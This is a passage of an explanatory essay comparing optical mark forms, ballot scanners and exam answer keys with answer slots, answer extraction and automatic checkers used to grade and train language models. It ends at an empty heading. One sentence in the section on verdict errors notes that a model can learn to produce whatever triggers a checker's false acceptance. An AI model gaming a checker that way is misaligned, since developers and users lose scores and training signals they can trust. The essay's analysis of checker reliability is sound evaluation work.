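# Making AI answers easy to check: what optical mark forms can and cannot teach

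## Two jobs in checking an answer: reading it and judging it

Optical mark recognition (OMR) collects information from paper forms by checking fixed positions for marks. Schools use it for multiple-choice exams, election offices for ballots and statistical agencies for censuses. A scanner usually shines light on the sheet and measures how much each position reflects. Pencil and ink reflect less light than blank paper, so the machine can detect a mark without having to recognise letters, digits or words. A dark spot in the third bubble of row 12, for example, means that the candidate chose C on question 12.

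Recognizing characters is harder than detecting marks. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of printed text into computer text, and intelligent character recognition (ICR) does the same for handwriting. The ACE Project, a reference work on running elections, explains that OMR software works from the location of a mark. The UN Statistics Division says OMR "does not require a recognition engine". But someone has to train OCR software on the shapes each letter can take, according to the ACE Project. This is manageable for printed text because fonts are regular, but much harder for handwriting. One census form can call for both OMR and ICR. Statistics Canada's *3.4 Processing*, a teaching page on survey data, gives two questions from the 2021 census. One asked whether a person could hold a conversation in English or French and offered four circles, which suits OMR. The other asked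 for the first language the person learned at home and provided a row of boxes, one for each letter, which calls for ICR.

The UN Statistics Division's *Census Data Capture Methodology* (2009) has figures for how accuracy changes as the person filling in the form gets more freedom:

| What the respondent writes | Read correctly |
|---|---|
| A mark in a fixed position (OMR) | 99.5–99.99% |
| Digits, one to a box | 98% |
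| Digits, several to a box | 95–96% |
| Capital letters | 90% |
| Lower-case letters | 85–87% |
| Capitals and lower case mixed | 75–80% |
| Letters and digits mixed | 50% or less |

The manual's author ran the census business of a scanner supplier, and the handwriting figures are only indicative. The levels are also out of date, because recognition software has improved a great deal since 2009. The order is still useful, and it supports the principle that constraining the writer allows the reader to be simple. The same manual lists drawbacks of this constraint: OMR forms need special printing, members of the public find them awkward to fill in, and tick boxes do not suit every question.

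People can also constrain the answers of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user can ask it for one letter, a number in a marked place or a thousand words. Whether the constraint makes its answers easy to check depends on whether checking includes judging an answer as well as reading it.

### Reading and judging

Checking an answer involves reading it, to establish which answer the writer gave, and judging whether that answer is right. A mark form solves only the reading. The scanner can detect that the writer marked C, but not whether C is correct. For that, an exam board needs an answer key, a list of right answers that someone who knows the subject prepares months before the sheets come in. Because that person has already worked out the answers, the machine only has to compare two letters, which is largely why machine marking looks effortless.

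The SAT, the American college entrance exam, has had failures in both reading and judging answers. The reading failure came in October 2005. The official explanation was that damp weather had slightly stretched some answer sheets, causing scanners to miss correct answers where candidates had filled the bubbles lightly. Some scanning experts suspected human error as well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fixes for SAT's Bubble Trouble Face a Test*, 4,411 students received scores that were too low and 613 received scores that were too high. The remedy was to let the sheets dry for at least eight hours and scan them again a day later, with no change to the answer key.

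In May 1982 the answer key for an SAT question was wrong. The question showed a small circle rolling around a circle with three times its radius, and asked how many revolutions the small circle makes before its centre returns to the start. The choices were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9, and the key had 3. The right answer is 4. Rolling along a straight line as long as the large circle's circumference takes three turns, and Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* explains that travelling around a circle adds one more. Three students proved the mistake, and Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reported that the College Board, which owns the test, set about rescoring 300,000 exams without the question. Better scanning could not have helped, because a candidate who worked out the right answer had no bubble to mark.

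A checker is any procedure, program, model or person that accepts or rejects an answer. It can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). The scanners made false rejections in 2005 when they missed correct marks. Every point the machines gave on the 1982 circle question was a false acceptance, because the only answer they accepted was wrong. But reading and judging can each produce both kinds of error, so the kind of error does not show which job went wrong.

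Faulty keys are also common in the testing of AI systems, even when the computer can read the submission perfectly well. For computer code, the key is usually a set of tests that run the submitted program and compare its behaviour with what the task requires. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to existing software, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Others covered too little of the requested feature, so they accepted incomplete work. OpenAI had earlier recommended this benchmark as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, whose tests had similar faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of that older benchmark, in which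 at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audited subset consisted of problems that models often failed.

### One question in three formats

Take the question "What is 15% of 240?", to which the answer is 36.

On a mark form with four options per question, the candidate fills the bubble next to 36, say option C. Reading the answer takes one measurement of darkness per bubble, and judging it takes one comparison with the key. A weakness of the format is that a candidate who guesses blindly will be right a quarter of the time, and no scanner can detect the guessing.

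If a number field replaces the bubbles, guessing becomes nearly useless, but reading the answer takes a few more rules. The candidate may enter "36", "36.0" or "thirty-six", and a program that compares strings will accept only the form in its key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but which a string-matching checker may treat as different. A field that accepts only whole numbers without units removes most of this trouble for the present question, but it would not work for a question whose answer is a fraction.

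A third candidate writes a paragraph explaining that ten percent of 240 is 24, half of that is 12, and together they make 36. A person can see at a glance that the answer is 36, but a program has to work out which of the numbers is the answer. The rule "take the last number" works here, but it would fail if the candidate added that a rough estimate would have been 35.

Once the program has found the answer, it compares it with the key's 36 in the same way whether the candidate filled in a bubble, wrote a number or wrote a paragraph. If the key contains 34 by mistake, all three correct candidates lose the point. Without a key, the paragraph is the easiest to judge because a reader can follow its two steps, whereas a reader with only the bubble or the number has to redo the sum. So a format that makes an answer easier to read can remove material that would have helped in judging it.

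### Why cheap checking matters for AI

People who use AI systems have to decide whether to rely on each answer. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, respondents used 66% of AI outputs at work unchanged or with only minor revisions, but that may simply mean the outputs were good. An experiment with planted errors gives firmer evidence of overreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that suggested a wrong answer to three of them. Participants kept relying on wrong answers even though a button next to the chatbot opened a web search for the question. A browser extension logged the pages they visited. Some participants checked everything and others never checked, which depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on any property of the answer.

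Participants in this experiment had no trouble reading the chatbot's answers, since the options were fixed and they had to say after every question which one it had chosen. They had difficulty judging the answers, even with a search button. Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy, although consulting another AI source did. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the available sources conflict or mislead, so a web search probably helps more on everyday questions.

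Making answers easier to judge does seem to help. In a review of such studies, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that source citations and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, and general warnings had the weakest effects. Most of the studies recorded only whether people relied on the answer, so the role of checking is largely inferred. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes affordable verification a condition for safe automation. The AI must do the task for less than a worker's wage, and the cost of human verification must also stay below a limit. On this account, users don't need to understand how the system works, provided they can afford to verify its output.

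Training creates a demand for verdicts on another scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers train a model by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. One round runs as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the answer key.
3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not.
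4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards for their group become more likely, and the rest less likely.

A widely used algorithm for the last step, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers the percentage question 16 times and gets it right 4 times. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

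Training a reasoning model can take millions of verdicts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the report on an influential reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step. Human markers would need about 44 working years of 2,000 hours to check those 5.3 million responses at a minute apiece. Even a small experiment needs a great many verdicts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026) estimates 199,662 calls to its program verifier in one run.

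The same report separates the two jobs. For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a simple rule can find it and check it against the stored solution. The model earns a separate format reward for enclosing its reasoning in the required tags, whether or not the answer is right. Similar rules remain in use. In the experiments of *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the program looks for the answer only in the last 300 characters of each response.

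Errors in the verdicts weaken the training signal. Gupta and Joshi show that random errors multiply it by 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. With 5% false acceptances and 15% false rejections, 80% of the signal is left. When the two rates add up to 1, no signal is left. Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers a false acceptance.

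### Wei's argument about verifiable tasks

Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay full of factual claims may take longer than writing the essay.

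Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls the "verifier's law". He names five conditions. People agree on what a good solution is (objective truth). A checker can verify each solution in seconds (speed) and many solutions at once (scale). Its verdicts correlate closely with solution quality (low noise). It can also rank solutions by quality rather than only pass or fail them (continuous reward).

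Wei also points out that people can improve the asymmetry by working in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check a competition math problem that may be hard to check from scratch, and running code against a good set of tests is quicker than inspecting it. Preparation helps less with a request like "Name a Dutch soccer player", because a list of famous players would still leave out many correct answers.

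Wei supports the law by observing that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that are easy to verify. This evidence is limited because, as he acknowledges, hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few to compare with. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests a narrower point, using language models to check other models' solutions. Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle about satisfying many small conditions at once, were easier to verify relative to their difficulty than matrix multiplication, which has no comparable shortcut for checking. This supports the asymmetry but doesn't show how much easier such tasks are to train on.

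A fixed answer format helps with some of Wei's conditions more than others. It helps most with speed and scale, since a program can read a letter or a boxed number in a moment and read millions of them in parallel. The whole check is fast, though, only if there is also a key or some other quick way to judge the answer. The format reduces noise only partly, because it prevents misreadings, such as taking 35 for the answer in the paragraph above, but not errors from a wrong key or a lucky guess.

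A fixed answer format does not give a question an objectively correct answer. If an examiner asks for a verdict on a poem and prints "good" and "bad" next to two bubbles, the scanner will read every sheet correctly, but readers will still disagree about the poem. A fixed format also doesn't provide a continuous reward. Wei suggests creating one by averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. With a number field, a checker can measure how far 35 is from 36, but a wrong bubble doesn't show how close the answer was.

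## How a mark form keeps ambiguity low

OMR can use simple machinery because the form's designer settles most of the difficult questions before anyone fills it in. The designer decides where marks may go, how dark they must be and what happens to a mark that is too faint to read clearly.

IBM introduced one of the first mark readers, the 805 Test Scoring Machine, in 1937, according to Lopresti, Nagy and Barney Smith in *Document Analysis Issues in Reading Optical Scan Ballots*. It detected pencil marks electrically rather than with light, because graphite conducts, and people had to fill most of a fairly large bubble for the machine to sense it. Everett Franklin Lindquist, who developed standardised tests in Iowa, needed something better and applied for a patent on an optical scanner in 1955. IBM brought out its own optical readers in the early 1960s. One of these, the 1231 Optical Mark Page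 Reader, could handle 2,000 sheets an hour, and its manual explains nearly every decision behind the form.

### One sheet through the IBM 1231

A sheet for the 1231 is the size of American letter paper and has up to 1,000 mark positions, in 50 rows of 20. The manual from IBM (1963) requires two kinds of ink. The headings, instructions and outlines of the mark positions use an ink that reflects nearly as much light as the paper, so people can read this printing but the machine doesn't detect it. The timing marks, a column of short bars down the right-hand edge, use a black ink that reflects little light. The only other dark marks should be the ones a person makes with a number 2 pencil when filling in the sheet. A softer number 1 pencil leaves a residue after erasing, which the machine could read as a mark.

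Rollers carry the sheet under a set of photocells, each with its own lamp. Twenty cells cover the answer positions, and another covers the edge with the timing marks. A photocell produces less current when less light reaches it, so a drop in current indicates a dark mark. The machine takes readings only when a timing mark passes under its cell. Each row has two timing marks. The upper one triggers a reading of the ten positions on the left half of the sheet, and the lower one triggers a reading of the ten on the right. The machine doesn't have to search for answers because it measures 20 known positions per row, at times set by the marks printed on the sheet.

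It then puts each measurement into one of three classes. A good mark is dark enough to count. A poor mark, such as the trace of a thorough erasure, is so light that the machine treats the position as blank. An uncertain mark falls in between and could be a light pencil stroke or a careless erasure.

The operator uses a switch to choose how the machine treats uncertain marks. On the stricter setting, if a question allows one answer and the same group of positions contains both a good mark and an uncertain one, the machine ignores the uncertain mark, presumably because it is the remains of a changed answer. If the uncertain mark stands alone, the machine diverts the whole sheet. On the more lenient setting, it accepts a lone uncertain mark as the answer.

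Some answers are bad even though their marks are perfectly dark, as when someone fills in two options for the same question. The operator can set the machine to divert any sheet on which a question has no mark, several marks, or either. The machine counts marks by groups of five or ten positions, so this works only if the form's designer puts all of a question's options in one group. In a yes-or-no survey, for example, "yes" and "no" have to be in the same group.

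Diverted sheets go into a separate tray called the select stacker. It holds about 50 sheets, compared with 600 in the normal stacker, which suggests that IBM expected doubtful sheets to be fairly rare. When the 1231 diverts a sheet, it clears the sheet's data from its memory and sends none of it to the computer, so a doubtful answer can't enter the results before someone looks at it.

The machine also checks the sheet as a whole by counting its timing marks. A folded corner can hide a timing mark, and a stray pencil stroke near the edge can add one. Either fault makes the machine take its readings at the wrong moments, so it may misread everything further down the page. The operator sets a dial to the last digit of the expected total, which is 6 for a sheet with 106 timing marks. If the count ends in any other digit, the machine stops and turns on a warning light. This check is simple but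 incomplete, since it would pass a sheet with exactly ten marks missing, or one with one mark missing and one stray mark added.

### Why two thresholds work better than one

On the stricter setting, the 1231's uncertain class is a reject zone, a range of ambiguous marks or answers that a checker leaves undecided and passes to someone else. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, gives an example of how such a zone helps in its *Discussion Paper on Marginal Marks* (2006), a staff draft for a committee on voting-machine guidelines. The example is a hypothetical ballot scanner that measures only how dark each voting target is. The scanner counts a mark more than 30% dark as a vote and one less than 10% dark as no vote. Anything in between is a marginal mark, and the scanner returns the ballot to the voter.

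Scanners differ slightly, so the example allows each threshold to be off by 2 percentage points. If a mark is exactly 30% dark, a scanner with an upper threshold of 29% will count it as a vote, while one with a threshold of 31% will return the ballot to the voter. A mark that is exactly 10% dark may count as blank or cause the ballot to be returned. But no mark can count as a vote on one scanner and as blank on another, because a vote must be more than 28% dark and a blank less than 12%.

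If the scanner has a single threshold of 25%, with the same uncertainty, it must count every mark as either a vote or a blank. A mark that is 26% dark counts as a vote on a scanner whose threshold is really 24% and as a blank on one whose threshold is really 27%. A recount on another machine of the same model can therefore change the result. Even a second pass through the same machine can change it for marks very close to the threshold, because random noise determines which side the measurement falls on. Choosing a different threshold only changes which marks are affected. A more precise scanner narrows the range of affected marks but can't eliminate it.

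Using two thresholds makes disagreements between scanners much less harmful, because scanners now differ over whether to decide or ask, rather than over whether to record a vote or a blank. The disagreements are no less frequent, and may be more so, since they can now occur in two ranges, 8–12% and 28–32%, instead of one.

A reject zone helps only if someone can resolve the doubtful marks. At a polling station, the scanner can return the ballot to the voter. NIST's draft says that the scanner should identify the contest with the doubtful mark and let the voter either correct the ballot, which often means filling in a new one, or submit it unchanged. When postal ballots are counted at a central office, the voter is absent, so someone else has to examine each rejected ballot and judge what the voter intended. If no one will do this, the draft says it is better to turn off the reject zone, so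 that every mark counts as either a vote or a non-vote. This brings back the single threshold and its irreproducible results. The draft then requires only that the scanner treat marginal marks the same way in every ballot position, and advises making its readings as repeatable as possible.

VotingWorks, a non-profit maker of voting equipment, also uses a single threshold by default. The specification in its *Reliably Detectable Marks* counts a mark as valid when darker pixels make up more than 7% of the bubble area. At this setting, a half-filled bubble or an X counts, while a light dot or a fold in the paper does not. Election officials can add a second threshold that flags marginal marks, which lets them raise the main threshold without losing faint votes altogether. The 7% is not directly comparable with the percentages in NIST's example, because scanners measure darkness in different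 ways. But marks close to 7% raise the same reproducibility problem, and how much it matters in practice depends on how many voters make such marks.

### How clearly people mark their ballots

Most voters mark their ballots clearly. Trachtenberg (2012), in *Development of Appropriate Test Markings for Optical Scan Voting Machines*, analysed more than 300,000 ballots from three election offices for a NIST project. About 90,000 came from Vancouver, Washington, where voters fill in a rectangular box. On these ballots, the overall darkness of the box was enough to detect more than 99.9% of votes. The remaining votes were as faint overall as boxes containing a speck of dirt or a hesitation mark, the small dot a voter leaves by resting a pen on the paper. Trachtenberg concluded that these votes may be identifiable only from the shape and location of the mark.

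The Vancouver ballots contained more than a million votes, so even 0.1% would be around a thousand. That figure comes from a careful analysis of high-resolution images and doesn't measure how well counting machines performed. About 14,000 boxes that had seemed dark enough to contain a vote had no properly dark pixels, mainly because dust on the glass of Trachtenberg's own scanner had left streaks across the images. Inspection found only 53 possible votes among them.

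The kind of mark a form asks for also affects ambiguity. In Everett, Washington, voters draw a line to join the two halves of a broken arrow. Trachtenberg found that this leaves much less room for variation than filling in a box or an oval. Of 777,727 arrows with a mark at the centre of the gap, only 0.12% had no mark near the start of the gap and 0.27% had none near its end. Voters still crossed out choices and explained corrections elsewhere on the ballots, and one wrote "sorry" in the column of arrows.

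In a close election, a few ambiguous marks can matter. After a recount and a legal challenge, the margin in Minnesota's 2008 US Senate race was 312 votes out of 2.9 million, or about 0.01%. State law required officials to count a vote whenever they could determine the voter's intent, so a check mark could count even though the instructions were to fill in the oval. Lopresti and colleagues point out that two readers, human or machine, can interpret the same marginal mark differently, and that optical scan systems usually give no warning when they misread one.

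A broader definition of a marginal mark gives a much higher figure than Trachtenberg's. Bajcsy, Li-Baboud and Brady (2015), in *Systematic Measurement of Marginal Mark Types on Voting Ballots*, compared the marks on 800 ballot images from Humboldt County, California, with an ideal filled oval and an ideal empty one. They classed 461 of nearly 9,900 marks and blanks as marginal, a little under 5%. They deliberately set lenient limits to keep as many unusual marks as possible, so this figure is not an error rate. Many of the 461 were probably readable, including some that people later described simply as filled.

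The researchers then asked ten people to sort the 461 marks into types, such as check, cross, lightly filled and partially filled, and eight of them finished. A mark kept its label only if at least seven of the eight (87.5%) agreed on it. Only 168 marks stayed in the set. Not all of the other 293 were disagreements, because the researchers also removed marks that most assessors called filled. The assessors were also naming shapes rather than deciding whether someone had voted. Still, the result suggests that the people who review the doubtful cases from a reject zone may not agree about them either.

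### Marks and handwriting on the same form

Tax forms allow a more direct comparison between marks and handwriting, because the same people produce both on the same sheet. Garris and Dimmick (1994), in *Evaluating Form Designs for Optical Character Recognition*, tested 570 redesigned US tax forms that people had filled in by hand with set values. NIST's recognition system read them with these results:

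| What the person had to fill in | Characters misread | Fields misread |
|---|---|---|
| A circle to mark or a space to sign | – | 2% |
| A money amount, with spaced boxes for the digits | 11% | 12% |
| A money amount, in one long box | 20% | 20% |
| Counts and Social Security numbers | 24% | 26% |
| Names, addresses and other text | 45% | 43% |

The handwriting figures come from different versions of the system, the best of which reduced character errors on the boxed money amounts to 10%. They are also more than thirty years old, and current software would do far better. Spaced boxes for the digits nearly halved the errors in money fields. That difference is more lasting evidence, because the same system read the same kind of information in both kinds of field.

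The 2% for circles and signatures includes mistakes by the people filling in the forms. Everyone was supposed to mark one particular circle, for instance, but it was blank on 24 of 550 forms. Garris and Dimmick found that the system detected every mark people did make in that circle.

People's mistakes had an even larger effect on the handwriting results. In one money field, 40 of 169 entries were blank or wrong, or had problems such as crossed-out digits and badly formed numbers. With those entries removed, the character error rate for the field was 2.8%. The researchers suggest detecting such entries and sending them to a human operator, which would give handwriting a reject zone as well. That zone would have to be large, though, since almost a quarter of the entries in this field had a problem.

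### When the pen or the printing is wrong

A scanner can also fail to read marks that look clear to the voter. In Napa County, California, in 2004, scanners did not count some ballots marked with gel pens. According to VentureBeat, the manufacturer said the machines were set to read carbon ink, while many gel pens contain dye-based ink. Officials discovered the problem only because state law required them to count 1% of the ballots by hand.

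Printing errors can be just as hard to notice. In November 2024, Weston County in Wyoming used two incorrect versions of its ballot alongside the correct one. The positions on the incorrect versions had moved down, so the scanner recorded votes for Chip Neiman, a candidate for the state legislature, as undervotes (no choice made), according to Wyoming's secretary of state in News Letter Journal's *State officials certify election results despite objections*. The first count gave Neiman 166 votes and recorded 1,289 undervotes, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Weston County Unofficial Precinct-by-Precinct Summary* (2024). A recount gave him 1,269 votes, according to WyoFile's *Wyoming state canvassing board certifies election amid Weston County concerns*.

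Checking for missing marks helps little in such a case, because voters are allowed to leave a contest blank. State officials became suspicious on election night because Neiman was the only candidate on the ballot for that seat and there were so many undervotes. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Subcommittee on Weston County Clerk 2024 Post-Election Audit* (2025) describes how a second safeguard failed. Counties must check at least 75 randomly chosen ballots after an election, but the county clerk's first audit reported none of the misreadings. A second audit, filed six days later, found discrepancies on 21 of the 75 ballots. The secretary of state told the subcommittee that in a contested race, the undervotes might not have stood out enough for anyone to investigate.

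A printing fault in Maricopa County, Arizona, in November 2022 was easier to recover from because the scanners rejected the affected ballots. Printers at some polling places did not get hot enough to fix the toner to the county's long, heavy ballot paper. McGregor (2023) explains in *Maricopa County 2022 General Election Ballot-on-Demand Printer Investigation* that some of the toner flaked off, which left the timing marks too faint for the on-site scanners. The fault affected 16,724 ballots, according to Axios' *Equipment failure caused Maricopa ballot problems, report concludes* (2023). More powerful scanners at the central election office could read most of the rejected ballots.

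Some Maricopa printers also resized ballots to fit the page, which moved the timing marks so far that even the central scanners could not read the ballots. Bipartisan teams copied those votes onto new ballots for the scanners to count. McGregor notes that court proceedings later established that the county had counted all the votes. The false rejections caused delay and extra work, but officials knew which ballots needed attention. In Weston County, the scanners accepted the misprinted ballots, so officials first had to discover that something was wrong.

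### Design rules for a form that is easy to read

These machines, measurements and failures support seven rules for designing a form:

1. Give every answer a fixed position with enough space around it. On the tax forms, the system wrongly detected a mark in about 7% of the circles at one cramped position, because handwriting from the field above ran into them.
2. Allow only a few kinds of mark, and tell people how to make them. IBM asked for a pencil line the full length of the position and at least two-thirds of its height. The price of this rule is that a form can ask fewer kinds of question, which also affects what an exam can test.
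3. Leave a wide gap between a mark and a blank. On the light meter that IBM specified, paper had to score at least 50 millivolts and the ink for outlines and instructions at least 48. Timing marks could score no more than 30. Answers printed by machine were reliable up to 37, which left a clear gap below the outlines.
4. Put a reject zone in that gap, and make it wider than the scanner's measurement error. If the zone is too narrow, a mark can still be a vote on one machine and a blank on another.
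5. Return doubtful answers to the writer, who knows what the mark was supposed to mean. If the writer has gone, someone else has to decide, preferably using written rules about which marks to accept.
6. Build a check of the sheet into the sheet, as the 1231 does by counting timing marks. Compare a random sample with the originals by hand as well, because counting timing marks would not have revealed the gel ink in Napa County.
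7. Publish the specification, including which marks the machine can reliably detect. NIST's draft describes a system without such a specification as using a "mystery algorithm" and says that it can't be certified. It also sets a minimum that every scanner must meet: detecting a dark pencil line 1 mm thick that runs the whole length of the target.

A good specification also covers the paper. IBM allowed a damp sheet to expand by at most 0.2% in one direction and 0.07% in the other. Four decades later, damp paper was the official explanation for the SAT misreadings of October 2005. Education Week (2006) reported that about 5% of the corrected scores rose by 100 points or more out of 2,400.

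When a machine makes the marks, the reject zone can help detect faulty equipment. Some voters choose candidates on an electronic device, which then prints or marks a paper ballot for them. Such a ballot should contain no marginal marks. According to NIST's draft, if a scanner finds one, either the marking device or the scanner is probably broken, although the voter may have ignored the instructions and marked the ballot by hand. The scanner should then alert an election official, since asking the voter to make a darker mark would not fix the fault.

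## Fixed answer slots for language models

The closest thing to a bubble in a language model's output is an answer slot, a fixed place where the final answer must go. For a multiple-choice question, the slot usually holds an option letter. For a maths problem, the model writes its result after a set phrase such as "Final answer:" or puts it in a box with the typesetting command `\boxed{36}`. When another program will use the output, developers often ask for JSON, a text format with named fields, and the model puts the answer in one of them, as in `{"answer": 36}`.

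A model outputs a stream of text rather than a sheet of bubbles, and it may not use a slot even when asked to. The program that reads the output therefore has to find the slot first.

### From exam sheets to AI benchmarks

Option letters come from multiple-choice exams, and the whole-number answers in many maths benchmarks come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The AIME began in 1983 for students who had done well enough in a larger multiple-choice contest (Scholes, 2003, *American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME)*).

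Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 000 to 999, which candidates mark on an answer sheet with a number 2 pencil rather than choosing from listed options. Under the instructions in *2020 AIME I Problems* (2020), only properly marked answers count. The Mathematical Association of America's contest manual (MAA, 2008) gives the same range. So does Art of Problem Solving's *1983 AIME Problems* for the first contest, although the site may have added its standard wording to an old paper.

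This rule suits a machine-read sheet so well that the organisers probably had one in mind. With leading zeros, every answer has three digits, so three columns of ten bubbles are enough. But the format alone doesn't prove why the organisers chose it. Whole numbers also help human markers by avoiding arguments over equivalent forms. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

The format also affects the questions. In one AIME problem, the solver finds a cosine equal to −3 + √8, which can't be entered as three digits, so the required answer is the sum of −3 and 8. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, stores this answer as "005.", with the exam sheet's leading zeros and a stray full stop.

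Contests with such answers are convenient for AI developers because the key already exists and a simple program can apply it. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* is a benchmark of 45 AIME-style problems written by students in an olympiad training programme. Its prompt still specifies that the answer is an integer from 000 to 999, although the model has no answer sheet to fill in. The existing keys also make contest problems suitable for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

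### How a program extracts an answer

Suppose a model has to work out 15% of 240 and finish with "Final answer: X". Answer extraction then takes three steps:

1. The program searches the response for the phrase "Final answer:".
2. It cuts out the rest of that line and removes any spaces around it, which leaves "36".
3. It passes "36" to the checker, which compares it with the key.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind and gives an example of a failure at each of the first two steps. A small Llama model correctly explained what ISA stood for in a passage but never wrote "Final answer:", so the program found nothing. A Falcon model solved a geometry problem and wrote the phrase, but also put its answer, 45, in a box. The program extracted the box along with the number, so the result did not match the 45 in the key.

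Developers can add rules for responses that miss the slot. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks such as adding, sorting and finding an average. Their program looks first for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "The answer is", then for an answer in a block of code, and finally for one in the last lines of the response. It also checks that the model didn't just copy the number from the question.

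This program extracted an answer from 98.7% of 2.1 million responses, leaving about 27,000 without one. Each extra rule reduces the blanks but increases the risk of reading the wrong number, because a number in the last line is weaker evidence of a final answer than a number in a box. Lowering the darkness threshold on a mark scanner has much the same effect.

### How often models miss the slot

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and counted the responses in which the program could not find an answer. The table gives the percentages for some of them. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, SQuAD-v2 has questions answered with a phrase from a passage, GSM8K has school maths problems and MATH has competition maths problems. Model sizes are in parameters, the model's adjustable numbers.

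| Model | MMLU | SQuAD-v2 | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2, 135 million | 97.6 | 50.8 | 40.6 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 9.0 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 2.6 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 2.3 | 0.3 | 18.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 billion | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 |
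| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact miss rates matter less than the pattern. Larger models usually miss the slot less often, and misses are far more common on competition maths than on multiple choice. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, is a striking exception to the size pattern. It missed the slot on 92.1% of the MATH problems, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model missed it on 18.5%.

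The large Llama model had solved most of these problems, but it must usually have written the answer in a form that the extraction program didn't recognise. The researchers also had another language model judge every response, and its verdicts matched those of human assessors in 97.5% of 3,212 comparisons. Compared with the judge's verdicts, the program underestimated the large Llama model's accuracy on MATH by 73.1 percentage points, 71.5 of them because of missed slots.

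On the 2024 AIME problems, the models failed to put an answer in the slot in 13% to 100% of responses. Many of these responses were probably cut off, because the researchers limited each one to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and AIME solutions tend to be long. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, missed the slot on half of the AIME problems but on hardly any of the school problems.

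How often a model misses the answer slot doesn't by itself show how far its score is wrong, because a response that misses the slot may also have a wrong answer. The Apertus model with 8 billion parameters missed the slot on half of the 2024 AIME problems, but this didn't lower its score, since the judge accepted none of those responses either. Ministral-3, with 14 billion parameters, missed it on 93% and lost 50 percentage points of accuracy.

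### Double marks, stray marks and blanks

Srivastava and colleagues describe three extreme ways in which a response can go wrong, and each resembles a fault on a mark form.

A model that contradicts itself may produce the equivalent of a double mark. When asked for the largest of five numbers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini gave 89, then suggested it might be 45, and then went through the list several more times. It put only 89 in the box, so a program that looked there would have read the answer correctly, but one that searched for phrases like "the maximum is" could have found more than one candidate.

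Random text after the answer is like a stray mark on a form. A small Qwen model correctly calculated 567 − 234 as 333, then wrote more than 800 random characters, including digits. A rule that takes the last number in the response would probably have returned some of these digits instead of 333.

A model that repeats itself endlessly can leave the answer slot blank. Another Qwen model, asked to find the most frequent number in a list, counted correctly but then wrote the letter "n" more than 900 times until it reached its length limit. Such failures to stop made up less than 2% of the long responses that the researchers classified by hand.

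Length limits are probably a more common cause of blanks. When Srivastava and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for following instructions fell from 99% to 50%, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 35%. Some of that loss must come from unfinished calculations, so better extraction could not recover all of it. A model that writes its answer last can be cut off before it gives any answer, whereas a candidate who runs out of time on a mark form still gets credit for earlier marks.

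### When the number is clear but the program misreads it

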